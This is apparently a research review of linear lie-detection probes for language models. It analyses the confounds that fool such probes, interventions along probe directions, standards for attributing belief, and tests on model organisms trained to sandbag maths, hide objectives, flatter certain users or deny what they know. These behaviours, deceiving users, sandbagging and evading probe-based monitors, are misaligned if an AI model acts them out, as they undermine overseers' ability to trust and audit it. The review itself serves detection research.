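To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues train their probe on true and false statements and also on yes/no questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" gets the label "honest" although it disobeys the prompt, and "No" gets the label "deceptive" although the model assigns it more than 99% of the probability.

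The perfect score on the bracket test isn't surprising, because the training data break the same link. The persona results are better evidence, because the probe wasn't trained on any of those personas. When both replies followed the persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B. The forced-opposite questions used a new topic, chemical symbols, but a version limited to the older probes' topics did just as well, so the gain comes from the forced answers.

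Fictional worlds remain the hardest case for the probe. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.693. The researchers suggest that models have been trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real one. By design, this probe also flags an actor's lines, so it doesn't suit an auditor who wants to flag only attempts to mislead.

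### Clues in the text

A probe may also rely on the wording of the reply. The standard check is to train a classifier on the text alone and see how much the activations add.

Liars' Bench, for example, includes lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the Llama 3.3 70B version, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies claim to know the answer. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

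The paper shows how this can mislead. It builds *persona directions* by having a model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between their average activations. One direction compares four characters who deny knowledge they have with six honest ones. On the dangerous questions, its balanced accuracy was 0.910. It flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest claims to know, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials. The balanced accuracy stayed high only because denials made up just 135 of the 2,000 honest replies.

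#### Holding the words fixed

The strongest control compares identical replies. In the Llama data, 78 lies and 112 honest replies read exactly "I do not know the answer." A classifier given only the reply must score them all the same. On these replies, the three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721, below the upper end of the range that held the middle 95% of 1,000 random directions, which was 0.733. Random directions can score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the activations contain information about the questions.

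*The Geometry of Lies* also tests a *knowledge direction*, built without any deceptive characters. The model gets 60 questions it can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers insert the same denial after each question and take the difference between the two groups' average activations. The next table compares this direction with the upper end of the random range on identically worded denials.

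| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper end of the random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B (34 lies; only the opening sentence is identical) | 0.585 | 0.622 |

This is fair evidence that the direction in Llama and Mistral detects something beyond the reply's wording, but that may not be knowledge. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on a second set with matched pairs. Holding the reply constant still leaves differences in the questions' wording that the direction could be detecting, and these are harder to remove.

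Another control runs the same transcripts through two models. When a fine-tuned Llama denied knowing the user's gender, a knowledge direction built and tested on that model's activations had an AUROC of 0.861. The original Llama's activations on the same transcripts gave only 0.629, so the text alone can't explain the fine-tuned model's higher score. The result didn't hold on Mistral, where the fine-tuned model's AUROC was 0.440.

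#### What a weak text classifier rules out

Kumar compared his probes with a classifier that uses weighted word counts from the text. Subtracting the gaps he reports from the probes' AUROCs gives about 0.56 for the text classifier on Gemma 3 1B, 0.55 on 4B, 0.49 on 12B and 0.48 on 27B. The gap grew with model size because the text classifier went from slightly above chance to slightly below it, while the probes' AUROCs hardly changed. Kumar, however, takes the growing gap as a sign that the larger the model, the less its encoding of deception resembles the surface text.

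A text classifier can score below chance here if one copy of a question, honest or deceptive, is in the training data and the other is in the test data. The classifier learns to associate the words specific to that question with the training copy's label, which is the wrong label for the test copy. Even a weak probe would look good compared with such a classifier.

A bigger limitation is that the activations contain information about the system prompt, which determines the label. A text classifier that also received the system prompt would therefore label every reply correctly. If a classifier given only the reply performs poorly, that rules out simple clues in the reply's wording, but the probe could still be detecting the instruction to lie.

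### Style

If a probe has learned how a model's style changes when it is told to lie, a request to talk like a pirate may obscure that difference. Kumar's eight unusual styles reduced the 27B probe to chance at one layer but not at another. The next table gives AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B on the four styles that Kumar kept out of the varied training data.

| Style | Plain training, layer 27 | Plain training, layer 34 | Varied training, layer 34 |
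|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |

At layer 34, nearly all of the improvement from varied training comes from the Shakespearean and sarcastic styles, since the other two had little room to improve. Sarcasm may be the hardest because an honest sarcastic answer can be literally false.

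It isn't clear how large the problem was originally, because the plain 4B probe's results also differed between Kumar's two experiments. On robotic answers, for example, it scored 0.542 in one experiment and 0.993 in the other. A careful replication would be more useful than testing more styles.

Varied training takes little effort and seems to help. However, Kumar notes that his probes give correct answers and lies similar scores when the prompt asks for deception. He therefore thinks varied training more likely made the probe better at detecting prompts that ask for deception than taught it features of deception itself.

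### Inserted text, format and length

Researchers often test probes on off-policy text, which the model didn't write. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, which cites Kirch and colleagues, probes perform worse when trained on such text. Off-policy text becomes a confound when only one of the two classes consists of it, because a probe can then succeed or fail by detecting whether the model wrote the reply.

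Von Klinski and colleagues' persona test has this problem because the model wrote the false reply under the persona prompt, while the researchers inserted the true one. They therefore also tested both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false reply is the inserted one. With the assistant prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.328 to 0.991, and the Apollo probe's rose from 0.438 to 0.819.

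The researchers conclude that inserted text alone doesn't explain the earlier failures. This is right if it means that unfamiliar text doesn't degrade every probe. But a probe that treated any out-of-place reply as dishonest would produce the same pattern. It would rate true replies as more dishonest than false ones after the persona prompt and do very well after the assistant prompt. The swap is most useful for comparing a single probe's two scores, because a probe that ignores who wrote the reply should do about equally well both times. The probe with forced-opposite training did, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.978.

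Format can affect a probe's results as much as content does. A probe trained at the last word of bare factual statements had an AUROC of only 0.628 on the personas. Reading the end-of-message marker instead raised the AUROC to 0.900, even though that marker is the same in every reply and so carries little meaning of its own. Adding the chat format to the training statements left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.899. Researchers should therefore check that the probe reads the same kind of token in training and testing before they attribute a failed transfer to the nature of lies.

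Length is the easiest of these confounds to check. Lies may be longer than honest replies because an invented story needs detail, or shorter because the model flatly denies something. Ranking the replies by token count gives an AUROC without a probe. If it is far from 0.5, the probe may be using length, and researchers can retrain and retest it on honest and deceptive replies of similar length. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length in FIBS for this reason.

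### Familiar wording

Language models usually give true statements a higher probability than false ones, so a probe may learn to detect how probable a reply is. In the persona data, the true reply was more probable than the false one in 83% of pairs on average, with each reply scored after its own prompt.

A probe trained on Apollo's data may learn this shortcut too, at least with the variants that use only true facts. A true statement is probably less expected when the prompt calls for deception, so the probe could learn to associate "deceptive" with surprising text.

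Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with a quiz in which the model earns points for false answers. After 16 rounds in which most answers were false, the false answer to the next question was more probable than the true one in all 100 test pairs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.399, so it scored the improbable true answers as more deceptive than the false ones more often than not. The DolusChat probe had an AUROC of 0.639. The Did-You-Lie probe and the probe trained on true and false statements in a chat both reached 1.000.

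Each question on this test comes with a line that states the correct answer, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting whether the reply matches the prompt. A harder version would leave that line out, so the probe would have to rely on what the model has learned.

The forced-opposite training data also address this confound, because the false answer is nearly certain and the true one very unlikely. The probe trained on these data had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the quiz for all three models. But the data break the links with probability and obedience at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more for the personas.

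### Transfer between datasets

Testing a probe on a different dataset can show that something is wrong, even if nobody knows which confound to look for. Kumar trained probes on three kinds of deception and tested each probe on all three. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B, with those for the 4B model in brackets.

| Trained on | Instructed false answers | Role-play | Contradicting its own belief (MASK) |
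|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 (0.998) | 0.460 (0.512) | 0.147 (0.215) |
| Role-play | 0.774 (0.874) | 1.00 (0.982) | 0.222 (0.854) |
| Contradicting its own belief (MASK) | 0.402 (0.327) | 0.502 (0.488) | 1.00 (1.00) |

An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the feature the probe learned is missing or irrelevant in the new data. An AUROC of 0.147 is more informative, because the probe still separates the classes fairly well, but in reverse. Whatever it detects must correlate with lying in one dataset and with honesty in the other. Looking for features that reverse in this way is a good first step towards identifying a confound.

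A bad choice of layer could also cause such failures. Kumar retrained the probes at the best layer for each test dataset and found that the average AUROC across datasets fell by 0.048 on the 12B model and 0.028 on the 27B model. He concludes that the kinds of deception have different representations. But his starting averages were 0.711 and 0.602, while his full transfer results give 0.575 and 0.418 for what should be the same condition. Until someone explains the discrepancy, his test is weak evidence that layer choice didn't cause the failures.

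Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on half of each of their four Liars' Bench datasets and tested them on the other half. At the deeper layer, these probes scored 0.82 to 1.00, compared with 0.13 to 0.84 for their earlier logistic-regression probe. The comparison isn't exact because the within-dataset probes were applied to the answer to a follow-up question, but the activations evidently contain enough information to separate the classes.

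The information the probes use may not be about lying, though. For denials of dangerous knowledge, the highest score from a probe trained within the dataset was 0.95, and on Llama's version of the same task, the presence of a denial alone gives 0.916. Training a probe within a dataset shows the best result available there, including any gain from the dataset's confounds.

Training on more datasets may help a probe transfer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, probes for Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on five others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. Probes trained on five of the Liars' Bench datasets averaged 0.850 on the remaining one. But a probe that transfers well may still be detecting a confound, because the datasets may share it. All three of Kumar's datasets, for instance, use system prompts to produce the deception. Testing on one dataset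 in which the suspected confound is reversed is more useful than testing on several new datasets in which it isn't.

The last table matches each confound with a test for it and the control that researchers have tried.

| Confound | Test that exposes it | Control | How well the control works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to lie | Score true replies to deceptive prompts | Compare obedient and disobedient replies to the same instruction | Unclear: AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080, from few examples |
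| Expected answer | Score cases where it differs from the truth | Train on honest and deceptive contexts together | 1.000 in a simple game, but needs labelled lies |
| Persona and obedience | Put true and false replies after the same persona prompt | Train on true answers that disobey the prompt | 0.900 to 0.988 on three models, weaker for some fictional characters |
| Words of the reply | Train a classifier on the text alone | Compare identically worded replies | Removes clues in the reply but not in the question |
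| Style | Test on styles absent from training | Train on several styles | 0.921 to 0.983 on Gemma 3 27B, but the probe may still detect the prompt |
| Inserted text | Swap which class the researchers insert | Require similar scores both ways | One probe passed, with 0.976 and 0.978 |
| Length | Rank replies by number of tokens | Match the lengths of honest and deceptive replies | Removes differences in length, but not in format |
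| Familiar wording | Make the false answer more probable | Train on improbable true answers | At least 0.993, in a test whose prompts state the correct answer |
| Unknown | Test on other kinds of deception | Train on several datasets | 0.850 on average on Llama 3.3 70B, and shared confounds remain |

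## What probe accuracy shows about the model's representations

Suppose a trading bot sometimes denies having received a tip, and a probe separates its false denials from its true ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The table lists four conclusions people might draw from this, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why the claim above it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the label from the activations | Accuracy on new examples, well above that of a probe trained on random labels | |
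| The activations represent falsehood | The probe still works where falsehood and its usual companions come apart | The label may go along with an instruction, a style or a common phrase |
| The model uses the representation | Changing the representation changes the output in the expected way | Information can sit in the activations without affecting any output |
| The model believes the statement is false | The same representation guides its answers across topics, wordings and tasks | The model may only track what is false in a story or for a character |

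An AUROC of 0.99 directly supports only the claim about decoding, and even that needs a comparison.

### Decoding and control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy might then come from the probe's capacity to learn rather than from anything the language model has computed.

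To measure this, they trained probes on ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a *control task* by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

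| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it memorised so well that this gain means very little. Shrinking its hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

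*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this measure because the control task gives each word a fixed tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that activations can't help with random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, so a probe scores worse if it takes a lot of effort to reach high accuracy.

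For an Apollo probe, a comparable control would give each training fact a random label and test the probe on other tokens from the same facts. If the probe did almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy would mostly reflect memorising. But a highly selective probe can still detect the wrong thing, such as an instruction to lie. The instruction leaves a trace in the activations that a linear probe can find without memorising anything.

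### Truth and the properties that go along with it

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give a simple example of a label that a probe could decode without finding truth. They retrained Azaria and Mitchell's true-or-false probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Accuracy on scientific facts was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, but fell to 37% to 41% on negated versions of such facts. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

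Levinstein and Herrmann think that adding more negations would not fully solve the problem. Training needs statements with undisputed labels, and among those, "true" picks out almost the same statements as "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists". A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would still have high accuracy. Statements that could distinguish them from truth, such as a prediction about the effect of a higher minimum wage, are often impossible to label with confidence.

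Dropping the labels doesn't solve this. The search that Burns and colleagues introduced looks for a direction that gives a statement x and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. But for any property P of the statement,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" passes the same test as "true". When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, it usually just found the word "not". At one layer, its average score was 0.99 for sentences without the word and 0.01 for sentences with it, and its accuracy was 57%.

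### Shifting activations along a probe's direction

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by changing the activations and watching the output. Marks and Tegmark did this with Llama 2 models. To find where to intervene, they first gave a model some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto. The swap made "TRUE" more likely relative to "FALSE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement (including the full stop) and the end of the prompt. They suspected that the activations at the end of the statement stored whether it was true.

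They then intervened on those activations using directions from several probes. The test statements were translations, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", which none of the probes had seen in training. Each direction θ was scaled to satisfy

w · (μ_false + θ) = w · μ_true

where w contains the probe's weights and the μs are the average activations of false and true training statements. Adding θ therefore gives the average false statement the score of the average true one. The researchers added θ for false statements and subtracted it for true ones.

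If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect of adding θ is

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding θ raises D for false statements to 0.5. The effect is the increase of 1.1 divided by the original gap of 1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means the shift does nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. When θ is subtracted instead, the calculation swaps true and false statements.

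| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
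| Cities and negations | Search without labels | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Search without labels | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
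| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Almost all of the difference of means' advantage over logistic regression is on the 13-billion-parameter model. Excluding the last two rows, its average effect there is 0.72, compared with 0.24 for logistic regression. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the averages are 0.83 and 0.79.

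Part of the gap may come from the scaling. For the difference of means, the formula gives a shift as long as the distance between the two averages. For any other direction, it gives that length times the cosine of the angle between that direction and the difference of means. A logistic-regression direction 70 degrees away would get a shift about a third as long, so a smaller effect wouldn't be surprising. Comparing shifts of equal length would show how much the direction itself matters.

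Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, so the labels were unrelated to truth. On some datasets, these probes classified true and false statements worse than chance. Yet on the smaller model, the difference of means between probable and improbable text changed the answers more than any logistic-regression direction for truth did. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on these translations. A model can evidently use a direction that doesn't represent truth. Negated translations would be a harder test, since the correlation is −0.89 on those.

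These interventions also changed how a model labelled a statement in its prompt, which is different from changing whether it lies. For a lie probe, the analogous result would be a shift that makes the model tell the truth while it still follows its other instructions. If the shift also made the model ignore a request to use square brackets, the direction might represent obedience.

### Criteria for belief

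Philosophers have tried to define what else an activation pattern needs to count as a belief. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses it for its task, and it can misrepresent the property. This sense of "represent" is stricter than the one in the table of claims above because it requires the model to use the pattern. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar conditions for information and use but drops misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain a model's successes and failures by themselves.

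Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest four standards for treating a pattern in a model's activations as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a pattern meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Existing lie probes meet some of these standards better than others.

A probe is *accurate* if it classifies most answers correctly on matters where the model should have true beliefs. Many lie probes do this on data like their training data. But Kumar's probe gave correct answers to deceptive prompts nearly the same scores as lies, so its accuracy depended little on what the model believed about the answers.

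*Coherence* requires the scores to be consistent with logic and across rewordings of the same claim. If the trading bot has a belief about the tip, a detector of knowing falsehoods should flag exactly one of "I received a tip" and "I received no tip", however the bot phrases them. It should also flag a sentence that joins the false claim to a true one with "and". The crossed follow-up answers that Hollinsworth and colleagues used come close to the first check, because "Yes" and "No" after the same reply always have opposite labels.

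*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the activations works across topics. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, a direction fails if it flips between topics, even if it separates true from false perfectly within each one. Kumar's probe for instructed false answers clearly fails this standard, since its AUROC was 0.147 when models contradicted their own beliefs.

Context can also change the direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared "truth vectors" with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, using four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never fully lined up. But each vector is the difference between a model's activations when prompted to support a statement and when prompted to refute it, so the angle may partly reflect how the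 model processes the instruction.

Showing that the model uses what the probe detects would require interventions like those of Marks and Tegmark, but on lies. Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along their vectors reliably flips the model's outputs, but here too the vectors could represent either truth or the instruction the model was given.

Harding's misrepresentation condition suggests also testing probes on false statements that a model believes. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a belief probe should classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as believed, but training on labels from an atlas would penalize the probe for doing so. Researchers could collect false statements that the model accepts consistently, in different wordings and in tasks where the answer matters, and exclude them from the probe's training data. A probe that classified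 these statements as believed would be detecting what the model believes rather than what is true.

### Calibrated probabilities and credences

A probe's probability is also easy to mistake for the model's *credence*, its degree of confidence in a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with a forecaster who relies entirely on her uncle's stock tips. He is always wrong, so she predicts the opposite of what he says. Her forecasts are accurate and use only information from him, but they aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't buy shares based on them. Likewise, a probe is trained to give accurate probabilities from the model's activations, however the model uses the information in them.

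A probe can be well calibrated without its probabilities matching the model's confidence, because calibration only compares the probe's probabilities with the labels. About 70% of the statements that a calibrated probe scores at 0.7 are true. If half the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that gives every statement 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even if the model's own probability for each one is close to 0 or 1.

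Dies and colleagues use calibrated probabilities from a three-class probe to estimate how probable a claim P is for the model. They then apply a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is another claim that the model doesn't reject. The *graded stability* of P is the share of these claims x for which the estimate for P stays above a threshold. For example, if the estimate for "Oslo is in Norway" stays above the threshold for 150 out of 200 other claims, its stability is 0.75. The threshold is the lowest "true" probability among the statements that the probe classifies as believed. With three classes, it could be as low as a third.

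A claim's probability explained only a median of 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the topic. In 83.3% of model-topic combinations, among claims with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more when someone repeatedly challenged the model in conversation. The estimates were also close to coherent, needing a median adjustment of 0.015 to 0.062 to satisfy the rules of a three-valued probability theory.

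These results are better evidence of something belief-like than classification accuracy is, because they concern coherence and behaviour, but they don't show that the probabilities are credences. Dies and colleagues describe their conditional probability as an operational estimator. They trained the probe behind it on "Given x, P" sentences labelled according to a logical theory, so some of the coherence may come from the labels. The link with behaviour is a correlation, so showing that the model uses these quantities would require changing them and checking whether its answers change accordingly.

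### When a probe finds nothing

A model's activations may contain information about a concept even when a linear probe for it performs at chance. Suppose one number in the activation is 0 for honest replies and either 1 or −1, equally often, for lies, so that both classes average 0. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues which implies that, when the class averages are equal, the best linear predictor gives every example the same output. Logistic regression would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5, although squaring the number would separate the classes perfectly. Hewitt and Liang found a milder case in the task of linking each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Neural-network probes still did better than the simplest probes after the researchers had tuned both for selectivity, which suggests that the simplest probes couldn't use some of the information.

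Information can also be linearly available without lying along the direction that the probe learned. According to Adarsh and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions, which explains some failures on negated sentences. An invented example shows how:

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
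| False, without "not" | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| True, with "not" | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, with "not" | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" would learn the direction (1, 1) and score at chance on sentences with "not". Retraining it on both kinds of sentence would give the direction (1, 0), which works for both.

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods that look for a single direction in a single layer make several further assumptions. These assumptions fail if the representation changes with the context, depends on interactions between layers or takes more than one form. The sample may also be too small. With 25 lies and 25 honest replies, an observed AUROC of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.34 to 0.66.

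Failed interventions need the same caution, because a different direction may succeed. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama, the logistic-regression direction from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements had an effect of only 0.07 on false statements, while the difference of means from statements about cities had an effect of 0.77. Someone who tested only the first direction might have concluded that the model hardly uses truth when it labels statements.

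A negative result is more informative if the researchers also retrain the probe on the new data, try other layers and tokens, and test a nonlinear probe. They should also check that the same procedure detects something they know is present. If these probes all fail but the check succeeds, the information probably isn't easy to extract from those activations, but the model might still compute it elsewhere.

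A reply that a truth probe doesn't flag may still be deceptive, because a true statement can mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive in this way.

Even for outright lies, how much an auditor learns when the probe doesn't flag a reply depends on the share of lies the probe detects. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a reply is a lie. With the corrected Apollo figures from role-play (a 73.2% true positive rate and an assumed 1% false positive rate), the absence of a flag lowers this to about 3%. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. At the same false positive rate, that would correspond to a true positive rate of about 5%, and the absence of a flag would lower the auditor's estimate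 only to 9.6%.

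## Tests on models whose hidden beliefs have been checked

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Anyone who labels a reply a lie is therefore claiming to know what the model believes. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough confidently labeled examples to evaluate a deception detector.

A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. The transcript is the same in all three cases, so if a probe doesn't flag the sentence, nobody can tell whether the probe failed.

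Proving that a model believes the sky is blue would show that it is lying when it denies this. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, any method that reveals a belief the model denies is itself a kind of lie detector. Researchers can therefore only test probes on lies that some other method can detect in at least one setting. It is an open question whether a belief that one method can reveal is also easier for other methods to find, so these lies may be easier to catch than the rest.

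Establishing what a model believes matters more for some uses of a detector than for others. An auditor who only wants leads can use a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general. Researchers can test such a detector by checking whether it helps catch the misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping its developers' control". To test detectors for that purpose, researchers need examples of lies where someone has established what the model believes.

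### What earlier test models believed

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some researchers had checked only how their models behaved. For example, password-locked models do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password, but the developers of one such set wrote that their models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose.

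Other developers had done more to ensure that their models held the hidden beliefs. In one family, each model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data, but the model might have learned which hints to give without representing the word. The best evidence of a hidden belief came from models trained to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it, because their developers had tested whether the assumption affected answers to other questions. In new tests by Cooney and colleagues, however, the model trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time.

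The base model can also be a problem. Several of these organisms use Llama 3.3 70B, which often claims to have hidden behaviour it doesn't have. One Llama organism, trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret objective. It also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. A probe may do poorly on this organism because the activations contain no stable belief about the objective.

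Even ordinary factual questions can have doubtful labels. For the Liars' Bench lies about dangerous knowledge, a model counts as believing the correct answer if it chooses that answer when nothing pushes it to lie. A model without safety refusals flagged 20% of the underlying questions as having the wrong answer marked correct, and another 10% as having several correct answers, an ambiguous one or none. It disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. A label can still be right when the answer key is wrong, because the tested model may believe the wrong answer, but a "correct" answer is then weaker evidence of knowledge. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects published results.

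### Thirteen models with a secret

To get better test cases, Cooney and colleagues trained reasoning models with seven kinds of secret. They used two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which would have given 14 models, but dropped one because it didn't lie consistently enough. Four of the seven kinds come from AuditBench, an existing collection of models with hidden behaviours.

| Model organism | Hidden behaviour |
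|---|---|
| Gender secret, female | Assumes that the user is a woman |
| Gender secret, male | Assumes that the user is a man |
| Maths sandbagger | Makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, but not in other languages |
| Animal welfare (AuditBench) | Dodges requests that could increase animal suffering |
| Contextual optimism (AuditBench) | Gives uncritical praise to users who seem to work at Anthropic |
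| Hallucinated citations (AuditBench) | Invents references when answering questions about AI safety |
| Self-promotion (AuditBench) | Makes itself look better than other AI models |

For each secret, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. Claude 4.7 Opus then wrote about 2,000 questions, some that should trigger the behaviour and some that shouldn't. The base model answered them with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the corrected answers, including the reasoning.

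#### Two checks on belief

The main check used the models' written reasoning. The researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

However, the model may be partly reciting its reasoning. The original system prompt told the model to think explicitly about its secret, and training taught it to reproduce that thinking. A model could learn to write "I know the user is female" without the sentence much affecting anything else it does.

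The researchers therefore also tested some of the organisms on tasks unlike those in training. They gave the gender organisms questions that didn't ask about the user's gender but whose answers could depend on it, such as the French translation described earlier. The Qwen 3.5 organisms assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases, and the Qwen 3.6 organisms in 78%. An earlier organism from Liars' Bench, trained to assume a male user, did so in 49%. Even a model that fully holds the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because some of the questions have good answers that don't depend on gender.

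The maths sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems, which included a puzzle disguised as a hedge-fund interview question. The behaviour therefore carries over to new problems, but the evidence is again the models' written reasoning. The researchers don't report a test like this for the four AuditBench designs, which make up 7 of the 13 organisms. For those, the filter on reasoning is the main evidence of belief.

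### How the detectors did

Each organism answered direct questions about its hidden behaviour and about similar things it had no reason to hide. A gender organism, for instance, was asked about the user's gender and about the user's age or hair colour. The table gives medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning as text.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, model organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, model organisms |
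|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie probe kept the most accuracy of the three, but its loss may be larger than the table shows. Cooney and colleagues say the figures for prompted lies come from the same models, but elsewhere they list balanced accuracies on the two base models of 0.93 and 0.88 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.95 and 0.84 for the Apollo probe. Measured from the averages of those figures, the loss is about 0.26 for the Did-You-Lie probe and about 0.38 for the Apollo probe.

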